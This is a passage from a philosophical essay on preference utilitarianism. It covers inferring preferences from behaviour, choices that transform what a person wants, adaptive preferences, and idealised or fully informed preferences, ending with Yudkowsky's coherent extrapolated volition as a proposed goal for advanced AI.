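- She wants to do exactly what she does. R is 1 for the action that π prescribes in each situation and 0 for every other action, and p always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. She never makes a mistake.
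- She wants to avoid exactly what she does. R is −1 for the action that π prescribes and 0 for every other action, and p always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. She fails every time.

They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In any pair that fits the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward yields π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. The three absurd pairs each add only a few lines of code to π, so they are about as simple as such a pair can be.

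A sensible account of a person would almost certainly be longer, since it has to include how strong each of her biases is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of their errors would have to include that difference. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer but do not prove it, and they concede that one could invent a programming language in which it is the shortest.

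A further result does not depend on how complicated people are. Take the correct account of someone, (p, R), and reverse both parts. The reversed wants are −R, and the reversed planner −p treats any wants as if they were their opposites. The two reversals cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The reversed pair predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple. The difference matters to a preference utilitarian because every benefit to this person under one account is a harm under the other.

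Nobody believes that a person they know wants the opposite of what they choose and fails every time. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about one another that don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they include beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption, common in machine learning, is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make errors at random, which rules out a person who always fails. But human errors are often systematic, and an observer who assumes they are random will mistake a repeated error for a preference.

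We could also look at how a person reaches her decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her strong hand, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she stays in. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he holds the winning cards. Staying in fits both aims, though they are opposites. If we could see that her calculation used the cards and not Bob's behaviour, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards, which also requires assumptions.

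We could instead ask her what she wants. But her answer is also behaviour, and we can treat it as evidence only if we assume that people generally know what they want and try to say so. This assumption is reasonable, and a preference utilitarian should make it. It rules out the absurd pairs and the reversed one, because they imply that nearly everything people say about themselves is false.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore shows that an observer cannot identify people's true preferences from behaviour and simplicity alone, not that people have none. Nearly everyone shares the assumptions needed to rule out absurd accounts, but people disagree about those needed to resolve the contradictions in this section. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people disagree about which answers to the Allais problem are rational, and that some change their minds after hearing an argument. In the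 mug case, two accounts are sensible. Either the student wants the mug about as much as $3.12 and exaggerates losses, or she wants it about as much as $7.12 and underrates gains. Her sincere answers support the first account when she is choosing and the second when she is selling. To pick one, an observer has to decide how much losses ought to matter to her, and under Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy that decision is hers.

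## When a decision changes what a person wants

A person can be consistent at every moment and still want opposite things at different times. Suppose Nora does not want children. If she stays childless, she will still not want them, but if she has a child, she will come to value being a parent above everything else.

| | Staying childless | Becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Nora now | 5 | 2 |
| Nora later, if she stays childless | 5 | 2 |
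| Nora later, if she becomes a parent | 1 | 10 |

The numbers are utilities, and we assume for now that all three rows use the same scale. Nora knows how happy she would be as a parent, and the 2 in the first row reflects this, but she does not want to become that person.

More facts will not help Nora decide, because even when fully informed she would rank childlessness first if she had no child and parenthood first if she had one, and neither ranking would be a mistake. Harsanyi corrects a person's beliefs but starts from her own wants, so his answer depends on which Nora we start from. She also can't decide by asking which choice she would regret, because she would be glad of whichever one she made.

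### Big decisions and transformative experience

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She called the largest personal decisions "opting". A person who opts knows that the decision will change her core beliefs and values and that she cannot reverse it. Afterwards, she continues to measure her life against the option she rejected. One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the throne to marry. A religious convert may change as much, but he typically feels that he has no choice.

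In a later version, *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. She asks whether he chose rightly, and on whose behalf anyone could answer. As Marcus Arvan explains in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), she concluded that decision theory cannot guide such a choice, because it needs a stable utility function and the choice replaces the person's existing one.

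L. A. Paul, who did most to bring these cases to philosophers' attention, adds a second difficulty. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she calls an experience personally transformative if it alters you deeply, for instance by greatly changing your basic preferences. She calls it epistemically transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it. She illustrates this with Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary, who knows every scientific fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary leaves, she doesn't know what seeing red is like, so she can't tell whether it will delight or terrify her, or how intensely.

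Paul thinks people without children are in Mary's position. A rational chooser has to put at least a rough value on each outcome. Someone who wants to base the decision on what having a child would be like for her can't do this, so she can't rationally choose on that basis to have a child or to remain childless. Cautious rules for choosing under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help, because they also require values for the outcomes.

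She could go by other people's experience instead. Paul cites survey research in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average than people without, though she notes the findings are mixed. But then Sally, who has always believed a child would make her happy, would have to stay childless because other parents are less satisfied on average. Paul finds it bizarre to give Sally's own feelings no weight.

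Critics reply that partial knowledge may be enough. According to Arvan's survey, some point out that a childless person can know what it is like to function on little sleep and can see how other parents cope. Others deny that people make big decisions mainly by imagining how the outcomes will feel. Ruth Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, argues that cases like Paul's and Ullmann-Margalit's, where a consequence of the choice transforms the person, raise no difficulty for standard accounts of rational choice.

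Ignorance is the smaller problem for a preference utilitarian, who already asks what people would want if they were fully informed. If information could include what parenthood is like, it would solve Mary's problem but not Nora's. Arvan reports a related point from Rachael Briggs, that personal transformation is a problem simply because preferences shift, which can happen without any remarkable new experience.

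### Four ways of choosing for a changing self

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew writes that he struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, partly because he had seen friends' values change when they became parents. He examines three existing solutions to the problem of how to choose when your values may change, and proposes a fourth.

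One solution is to deny that the person's basic values change. Pettigrew imagines that he most enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays. If a friend asks on Monday which to deliver on Friday, he should say chocolate. Throughout the week he values the pleasure of eating, and only its source changes. Harsanyi gives much the same answer to James Griffin's example of someone who dislikes caviar but would love it once he had trained his palate. Harsanyi replies that this person's informed preferences favour caviar with a trained palate and oppose it without one, so there is no conflict.

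Finding something that Nora values throughout is harder. The best candidate is getting whatever she prefers at the time. We would then judge each life by the values she would have while living it, and parenthood would score higher, by 10 to 5. Pettigrew objects that this makes it too easy to abandon one's values, since it would recommend any change, however drastic, that left a person better satisfied. It also gives odd results for long projects. He imagines Chinara, who badly wants to have written a novel but will stop caring about it once it is finished. She would never have what she wants while she still wants it, so this approach gives her no reason to write the book. Yet writing it would surely not be irrational.

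A second solution uses the preferences a person would like to have. Someone may prefer to remain childless but wish she wanted a family, and this might be a reason to have one. Nora has no such wish, and even if she did, it could change along with everything else, as it seems to have done for the man who became boring and then approved of it. Pettigrew also sees no reason to give priority to wishes about preferences. A person who prefers reality television but wishes she preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

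On a third view, to want something is to believe that it is objectively valuable. If Nora thinks parenthood has a one-in-five chance of really being worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing, its utility for her is 2. Having a child would change her estimate of those odds. She can treat her later self like anyone else who disagrees with her and ask which of them is better placed to judge. Parents may have learned something, but a change of opinion is not always evidence. Pettigrew notes that someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be confident he is floating in outer space, and that this gives him no reason to believe it now.

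Pettigrew rejects this view because it requires too many facts about value. There would have to be a correct answer to whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and to exactly how much better. A preference utilitarian has a further reason to reject it. Harsanyi holds that only a person's own informed preferences can define her interests, and he finds it hard to imagine an argument for any other standard.

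Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group and take a weighted average of their utilities. To keep the example simple, we can leave out Nora's past and give her present self the weight w:

score of a life = w × (its utility for Nora now) + (1 − w) × (its utility for Nora later in that life).

| Weight on Nora now | Staying childless | Becoming a parent |
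|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3/4 | 5 | 4 |

With equal weights she should have a child, and with three quarters of the weight on her present self she should not. The answer changes when w, the weight on her present self, is 5/8.

Pettigrew leaves the weights open at this stage. They might depend on how near a later self is in time, or on how much it resembles the present one. Both would favour Nora's current values, since the devoted parent is distant in time and very unlike her. A preference utilitarian might instead justify equal weights by extending impartiality between people to the selves within a life, since they already count a stranger's preference as much as a friend's. But we can't get the weights from Nora's preferences. Her present self would presumably want a high w and the parent a low one, so choosing which of them to ask already decides the matter. If we impose equal weights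 as a moral rule, Nora's wants are no longer the final test of what is good for her.

The average also depends on the common scale that we assumed at the start. If we halve the parent's utilities, her preferences stay the same, but with equal weights parenthood now scores 3.5 and loses. The same problem arose with Ana and the clinic, except that here both sets of preferences belong to one person. Nora's case is also worse in one respect, because the result depends on where we set the parent's zero. When we add up the utilities of a fixed group of people, moving one person's zero changes every option's score equally, so the ranking stays the same. But the parent exists in only one of Nora's two possible lives, so moving her zero changes only the score for parenthood. If we lower both of her utilities by 4, parenthood drops to 4 while childlessness stays at 5.

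### Counting only present preferences

Harsanyi avoids all of this by leaving out the later selves' preferences. The philosopher Richard Brandt had objected that desires change too much over time to serve as a measure of welfare. Harsanyi answers that a person's utility is the degree to which her life, as it is now and as she can reasonably expect it to become, satisfies her present informed preferences, not her past or future ones. For Nora this means setting w at 1, so she should stay childless.

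Relying on a person's present preferences is often sensible. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone if she waits three months. If she conceives now, she will probably love the child so much that she would not exchange it for any other. Almost nobody would call that a good reason to conceive now, and Deborah's present preferences rightly count against doing so.

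Harsanyi's answer is less convincing when a person can foresee regret. Suppose instead that Nora's values will shift whatever she does, and she knows that if she stays childless, she will regret it from the age of fifty for the rest of her life. She is still better off childless by her preferences at thirty-five, but worse off by her preferences at fifty.

Most people care now about how satisfied they will be later, so a defender can say that an ordinary Nora would already have given the regret some weight. But some people would decide, after careful reflection, that what they will want at fifty doesn't matter to them, and Harsanyi can't call this a mistake, because they have all the facts. If Nora is one of them, the older Nora's thirty years of frustration count for nothing in her choice. This is awkward for a theory that is supposed to consider everyone affected. If her decision would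 cause the same frustration to someone else who is now a child, a preference utilitarian would presumably want to count it.

Pettigrew explains what is unfair about this by comparing values with beliefs. If I decide for a group, I can listen to everyone and then rely on my own beliefs, because we are all trying to find the truth. But if I rely only on my own values, the others can complain that I have ignored theirs. He thinks a person's other selves have the same complaint.

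We can't simply tell people to avoid regret, however. In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would wish she had.

### Adaptive preferences

Nora's wants would change because of something she chose to do, but people also adjust their wants to circumstances they never chose. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The political theorist Jon Elster used the fable to criticize utilitarianism in *Sour Grapes* (1983), arguing that if the fox no longer wants the grapes, a utilitarian has to say that he loses nothing by going without them. Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive and distinguished them from the results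 of deliberate self-discipline, because the fox neither sets out to change what he wants nor notices that he has done so.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. His *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) discusses a health survey done in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, a much more deprived group. These were reports about health rather than preferences, but Sen thought that people who have never had much learn to want little in the same way. If so, a preference utilitarian will spend money on those who have kept their expectations high.

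Better information may correct some of this. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who lacked a reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme taught them about their situation, they began to demand better. Harsanyi could say that they had wanted clean water all along, in the sense that matters to him. But someone who has given up a hope because it was painful to keep, like the fox with the grapes, may know all the relevant facts and still not want what they once hoped for.

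### Learning to live with illness

Researchers have measured something similar in medicine, where patients usually rate life with their condition more highly than healthy people do. A common method, the time trade-off, is to ask people how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period with the condition. If someone thinks four healthy years are as good as ten on dialysis, they value dialysis at 0.4. In *The utility of different health states as perceived by the general public* (1978), David Sackett and George Torrance obtained average values for dialysis of about 0.39 from the public and 0.56 from patients.

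The difference matters when a health service decides what to pay for. A transplant that restores full health adds 0.61 for each year by the public's figure, but only 0.44 by the patients'. Because patients have adjusted to their illness, a cure looks less valuable. But when a treatment keeps people alive on dialysis, each extra year is worth more by the patients' figure.

In *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis and colleagues used handheld computers to ask 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people about their mood at intervals for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people who tried to predict the moods of someone on dialysis expected much worse moods than the patients reported. So the public is probably wrong about how patients feel, although a patient in good spirits may still badly want her kidneys back.

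Evidence from former patients weakens this explanation. A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, and surgeons can sometimes reverse it. In *Misremembering colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues compared current colostomy patients with former patients and members of the public. In time trade-off questions, current patients valued life with a colostomy more highly than former patients did, and the former patients' answers were close to the public's. Lack of experience can't explain this, since the former patients had lived with the condition. Either the former patients had forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients had talked themselves into accepting something they couldn't change, and both may be partly true. Because the study compared different people at one time, it can't show how any one person's valuation changed.

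A defender of preference utilitarianism can reasonably say that much adaptation is learning. A person who loses the use of her legs may discover that she cares less about running than she thought and more about her friends and her work. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warns against dismissing what disabled people say about their lives as mere adaptation. Doing so assumes that disability is bad for them and then discounts the best evidence that it is not.

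Elster suggested a test that does not depend on judging the lives. A preference that comes from learning should survive when the lost option returns, whereas the fox should want the grapes again as soon as he can reach them. By this test, the colostomy patients had not learned that the condition was tolerable, because they stopped rating life with a colostomy so highly once they no longer had one. But people can forget what they have learned, and a reopened option can tempt them into new mistakes. The test also can't be applied to many changes because the old option never returns. Nora, for example, can't stop being a parent to see whether she still prefers it.

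Parents' devotion to their children also grows after the alternative is gone, yet hardly anyone calls it an adaptive preference. The obvious explanation is that most people think it is good to love one's child and bad to put up with dirty water. Sen and Nussbaum can say this openly because they judge lives by what people are able to do and be. A preference utilitarian who relies on the same distinction has to draw it from the preferences themselves, and the contented parent's may look the same as the contented widow's.

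## What a fully informed version of a person would want

A defender might try to distinguish the contented parent from the contented widow by asking what each would want if she knew what it is like to live other lives. Harsanyi's appeal to informed preferences suggests this test, but he says little about how anyone would get so much information. Other philosophers have given more specific full-information accounts, which hold that what is good for a person is what she would want if she fully understood the lives open to her.

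### From Sidgwick to Railton

Mill thought that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. Because people are often disappointed when they get what they wanted, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered defining a person's good in a similar way, as what she herself would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are badly matched. Even if she knew every fact about him, she might not foresee how lonely the marriage would feel, so the forecast has to be emotional too.

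Some odd desires don't rest on mistaken expectations, so a forecast can't correct them. A man who grew up poor may hoard money although he knows he is now rich. Richard Brandt dealt with such desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He imagined a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the moments when they bear on what he wants. Repetition matters because a desire built up over years of conditioning will rarely disappear the first time someone thinks about it clearly. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this treatment. Because the person considers only facts, the process is supposed to keep out other people's values. But it also counts a pointless desire as rational if the desire is too deeply ingrained for any amount of reflection to remove.

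Sidgwick and Brandt both ask what a fully informed version of a person would want, but that version's needs differ from the person's own. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but his fully informed self has no wish to look it up because he already knows. Peter Railton solved this in 1986 by turning the informed self into an adviser. A person's good is what his informed self would want him to want, given his actual situation. In Railton's example, Lonnie feels ill while travelling abroad and craves milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

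### One viewpoint for every life

Lonnie's adviser needs to know a little about digestion, but someone advising a person on how to live needs to compare whole lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that this makes the approach unworkable. He argued that we can't properly judge some lives without experiencing them, and that having lived one life can make it impossible to experience another as it would otherwise have been. For instance, an adviser comparing all of a person's possible first kisses could experience only one of them as a first kiss.

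Suppose the adviser lives the lives one after another and comes to that of a woman who has never left her village or wondered what lies outside it. The adviser already remembers several cities, so she can't experience the village as this woman does.

Suppose instead that she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end. She experiences each life without memories of the others, but she judges them only afterwards, and remembering village life alongside a hundred other lives is very different from living it. If she ranks it low, that may be because it looks narrow to her by comparison. We could ask her for a verdict during each life, but no one would be in a position to compare those verdicts.

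Sobel had two further worries, which crazy88 and a co-author summarise in an essay on the online forum LessWrong. The returning memories might drive the adviser mad. Or she might consider her original self so limited by comparison that it would be better off dead, much as a person might view her own life after a severe brain injury.

In a related argument from 1995, Connie Rosati held that what people notice and enjoy in a life depends partly on their character, so an adviser who could appreciate every life would have to be both shy and outgoing, both devout and sceptical. Rosati also doubted that such a being would have any authority over the person it advised. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. A short-tempered man may care about becoming patient, but an adviser with the man's present motives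 and more facts may not want patience for him. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that ideals like this are among a person's motives too. That seems right, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the ideal relative to the temper.

David Velleman had found a different problem with Brandt's account in 1988. The same facts can affect a person differently depending on how we present them. A patient might refuse an operation after watching a film of it but agree after studying a graph of survival rates, although both are accurate. Showing her both would not settle what she would want if fully informed, because we would still have to choose how long she looks at each and which comes last. Brandt's requirement that the facts be vivid doesn't help, since it favours whatever makes a striking picture.

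Several writers reply that Sobel asks for too much. In *Against utilitarianism*, gwern argues that Sobel assumes an adviser who never errs, and that no moral theory could pass that test. Stephen Campbell compares judging lives to judging flavours of ice cream, which people manage without perfect precision. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser could know what a life is like without taking on the viewpoint of the person living it.

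These replies are good if we use the adviser only as evidence of what is good for someone. They are weaker if the adviser's preferences are what makes a life good, because then nothing else determines what counts as an error. crazy88's essay draws the same distinction and proposes replacing the single adviser with a parliament, an idea it takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. We imagine many versions of a person that have developed from different starting times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No member has to experience every life, so most of Sobel's objections don't apply. But the outcome depends on which versions are included and how they bargain, and the person's own preferences can't settle that. Pettigrew's weights on Nora's present and later selves raised the same problem.

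### Why idealise at all?

All these objections assume that we should consult an informed self if we could. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why someone who thinks that preferences make things good should want to do so. He compares informing a person to changing a watch's battery. We change the battery because we want the watch to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery could not make it wrong. Similarly, improving a person's information makes sense if her preferences detect what is good for her. But a preference utilitarian thinks that her preferences make things good for her, so there is no independent good for them to detect.

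Enoch considers other defences of idealising. One is that it gives more plausible results, but he thinks a theory needs a better motivation than fitting our judgements. Another is that it matches what people do, since most of us look into an option before trusting our desire for it. Enoch replies that we do this because we assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is a fact about value to find. He allows that a philosopher who openly proposes to revise ordinary thinking about value has a better defence. Sobel notes that this is a large concession, because many leading defenders of idealisation have proposed such a revision.

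Sobel's own answer is that information shows a person what she is choosing. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, we would clean her palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure she had not just brushed her teeth. These precautions ensure that she responds to the real taste of each flavour, and we can take them without knowing her favourite in advance or believing that she ought to have a particular one. Similarly, a woman who wants to marry a man she has misjudged wants the marriage she imagines. Her desire is fully for the marriage she would get only if she would still have it once she saw him accurately.

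Enoch had also claimed that anyone who ties a person's good to her desires should start with her actual desires, since otherwise her good might be alien to her. Sobel finds this implausible, because a visitor who asks locals where to eat would hardly object that the desires she'd form after hearing their answer are not really hers. Enoch was not convinced and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

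Sobel has the stronger argument about ice cream and about Ron's pneumonia. But his answer justifies idealising people only by giving them an accurate view of their options. It does not explain why an idealised person should be calm, free of malice or consistent. Dale Dorsey similarly says that critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked how different its roles can be. Sobel also accepts that his rationale weakens wherever a perfect forecast is unavailable. If his 1994 argument is sound, no such forecast is available for whole lives, which a full-information account was supposed to compare.

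### Values that the procedure creates

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks there is a more basic problem with what we are trying to idealise. He asks us to imagine Clippy, a robot whose program contains a line that makes it maximise paperclips. We could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that this line stayed the same. But we wouldn't need to idealise Clippy to learn what it values, because we could read the line.

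Carlsmith assumes that human beings have no clear line between their wants, beliefs and habits of thought. Idealisation is supposed to turn this mixture into a coherent set of values. We therefore can't require the procedure to preserve a person's values, because on this view her values are whatever the procedure produces. Nor can we check the result against an independent truth about value, since the view assumes there isn't one. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't infer a person's wants from her behaviour alone. Carlsmith's claim is more radical, because it implies that she may have no complete set of values to infer until we choose a procedure.

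A blow to the head or brainwashing could give someone coherent values, but nobody would call them her true values. Explaining what separates these procedures from a proper idealisation is difficult.

A mind that could hold full information might be very unlike the person whose preferences it is meant to clarify. Carlsmith imagines a descendant of himself, galaxy Joe, with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, in which intricate patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines, computing something that no human concept describes. Galaxy Joe says that it is a little like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz, but thinks that the short answer to whether it is conscious is no. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith knows that he would agree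 if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe, but he doesn't know whether that process would reveal what matters to him or turn him into a stranger.

A more ordinary case raises the same question. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or bad arguments. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she considers it a kind of brainwashing, but afterwards she would think it had opened her eyes.

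One possible test is that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its message was, as with a speaker who can convince anyone of anything. By this test, people's love of their home town would also be suspect, since they love it largely because they grew up there and would have loved another just as much. But the novel would pass, because it converts its readers by what it says.

### How the order of experiences can matter

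An idealised altruist will have read everything, including the novel, but she may also have had experiences that make her want to give more. Suppose Irene has $100,000 and would like to give half of it to strangers. Reading the novel would halve whatever amount she wanted to give at the time, while a month of volunteering in a hospice would halve whatever amount she wanted to keep at the time. To be fully informed, Irene would need to have done both.

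| Order | At the start | After the first experience | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, then hospice | $50,000 | $25,000 | $62,500 |
| Hospice, then novel | $50,000 | $75,000 | $37,500 |

The figures show how much Irene wants to give away. Both versions of her end up with the same information, but one wants to give away most of the money and the other wants to keep most of it. If a trustee is managing the money while she is ill and asks what a fully informed Irene would want, the answer depends on the order in which she learns the information, which nobody has specified.

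On these assumptions, she would never settle on an answer by going back and forth between the hospice and the novel. Her answers would approach about $66,700 after each stay at the hospice and about $33,300 after each reading of the novel.

Suppose instead that whichever experience comes first changes how she sees the other. Then she does settle, but the amount depends on the order. If she reads the novel first, the hospice strikes her as an appeal to guilt, and she stays at $25,000. If she volunteers first, the novel looks like an excuse for selfishness, and she stays at $75,000. Repeating either experience changes nothing, since each version of Irene can explain why the other went wrong. The trustee could average the two amounts and give away $50,000, but that would be the trustee's own rule for dealing with the disagreement, and no fully informed version of Irene wants that result.

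### Three ways to choose a procedure

If different procedures give different answers, we need a reason to use one of them. Carlsmith considers three places to look for it.

Some procedure for idealising a person's preferences might be best whatever she thinks of it. Full information is the obvious candidate, because it prevents mistakes about means. A man who loves a puppy that is really an unconscious robot would stop trying to make it happy if he knew. But defenders of idealisation usually also want to resolve conflicts between a person's basic aims. If the facts we have now don't settle what to want for its own sake, more facts won't either. One could answer that a fully informed person at least has all the relevant facts, and that the rest is up to her. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, but it leaves open which of the many possible informed versions of her we should ask. It would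 also be strange to decide whether to put down a dog by consulting a vastly intelligent being that had once been the dog, and he wonders why humans should be different.

Adding detail to the procedure brings in values. We might require the informed person to be calm, to have a vivid imagination, or to balance her general principles against her reactions to particular cases. Each requirement favours some conclusions over others. We can defend a scientific method by showing that it tends to find the truth, but we can't defend these requirements that way.

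We might instead use the procedure the person herself favours. This fits the spirit of preference autonomy, but she may be as divided about procedures as about other things, and her choice might depend on the weather or on what she has just read. It is also unclear why her preferences about procedures should overrule her other preferences, just as Pettigrew saw no reason to give priority to wishes about preferences. Finally, this approach implies that she cannot choose the wrong procedure, yet some people would choose one that shut out new information early and left them permanently deceived.

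We can't rule out a procedure by saying that the person wouldn't choose it if they were better informed, because we would already need a procedure to work out what a better-informed version of them would choose. We could instead require only that the person who comes out of a procedure endorses it, but far too many procedures would pass this test. For example, someone we had brainwashed into loving paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

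Mixing a person's actual and idealised attitudes does not help either, because any point at which we stop idealising is arbitrary. Suppose a person's values are what ten copies of her would agree on after thinking for a thousand years. A hundred copies with a billion years might catch a mistake that the ten missed, and further copies could check their work.

Carlsmith concludes that a person can make mistakes about how to get what she already values, but that no hypothetical version of her has final authority over what to value. She can treat her possible selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each one. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset to think that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self. At some point a person has to choose what to value, and her choice partly determines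 what she should value.

This conclusion is easier for a person to accept than for a preference utilitarian. Irene can decide what sort of person to become, and her decision then gives the theory a preference to count. But the trustee has to act while she is ill. If her values are not yet settled, he has to settle them for her, and then he is no longer satisfying her preference.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

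The most ambitious use of idealisation applies it to everyone alive. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) as a goal for an artificial intelligence powerful enough to shape humanity's future. He wanted to avoid writing his own moral opinions into such a system, since even well-meaning programmers may be badly wrong. He starts from a case much like Ron's. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him.

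Yudkowsky defines humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what people would want if they knew more, could think faster, were closer to who they would like to be, and had developed further together. An AI would model people's minds, predict how their wishes would change under these conditions, and look for agreement. Yudkowsky meant this only as a starting point. The AI would first work out what humanity would want to replace it with, which might be quite different.

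He describes three things that can go wrong when we extrapolate someone's wishes.

- Spread means that the result is unpredictable or could go several ways, as with Irene before we choose an order.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone who would refuse a banana if offered one, and complain if not, has a muddled wish.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Galaxy Joe is very distant.

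Where extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should leave the options open and let people decide later. It should require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose the AI extrapolates so far ahead that our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but not to make anyone eat them. The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who share it, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent. He soon suspected that these rules about influence belonged in a later system, not the first one. If nothing coherent emerges, the AI should shut down safely. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject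 it.

This is very different from preference utilitarianism, which adds up conflicting preferences and acts on the total. Yudkowsky's AI would act only where wishes largely agree. He explains in the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that "coherent" means the AI should act on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition, not that the whole volition will necessarily be coherent.

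Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect people's extrapolated wishes to agree. Many disputes rest on factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because each side hates the other, whereas the wishes of people who care about everyone add up. He accepts that different reasonable definitions of extrapolation might lead to different stable results, but this doesn't trouble him much as long as each result is a good place to live. That is a reasonable position for someone designing a safe starting point, but a preference utilitarian can't adopt it, because she needs to know which result people would prefer and by how much.

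Yudkowsky has since become more cautious. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he advises against giving this goal to the first advanced AI, because it is too complicated to get right. He also discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One suggestion is to ask what she would want after learning that her preferences are circular. If her answer varies a lot with how we explain this, we should fall back on something simpler, such as letting her choose her own toppings. This advice is sensible, but following it means giving up on finding her idealised preference in the kind of case that worried Velleman.

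The extrapolated majority might also be selfish. If 90 per cent of people would still want, after extrapolation, a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people, the system might produce it. Arbital suggests a veto based on the extrapolated wishes of the people who built the system. If the result were vetoed, the system would try again without the parts of anyone's extrapolated will that would ignore other people's interests if given unchecked power. This may well prevent a disaster, but it relies on the builders' own values to judge the outcome.

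In a note from 2023, Yudkowsky also accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining people's wishes. Suppose extrapolated people bargain over the future, and if the talks fail, one of them, picked at random, will decide everything. Suppose also that 1 per cent sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. If a good future is worth 1 and an empty one 0, failed talks are worth

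0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to the other 99 per cent. They would do slightly better to give up the whole future in return for not being tortured. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out starting from a random dictator.

A critic commenting on the Arbital page questions who should be included. One option is to give every living person equal weight, but others might propose including everyone who has ever lived or weighting people by their present influence, and each rule can be defended. crazy88's essay adds that extrapolating humanity may require extrapolating individuals first, in which case Sobel's objections apply here too.

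### When different procedures agree

The best reply is that the choice of procedure may not matter much. Nearly every reasonable way of informing a person may lead to much the same values, whatever she reads first. Even if they lead to different values, her possible informed selves may agree on enough for the idea to be useful. Carlsmith himself points out that hardly any of his would want to eat as many bricks as possible or to torture cats. The idea could still be vague, but so is "bald", which applies to some people even though it has no exact boundary.

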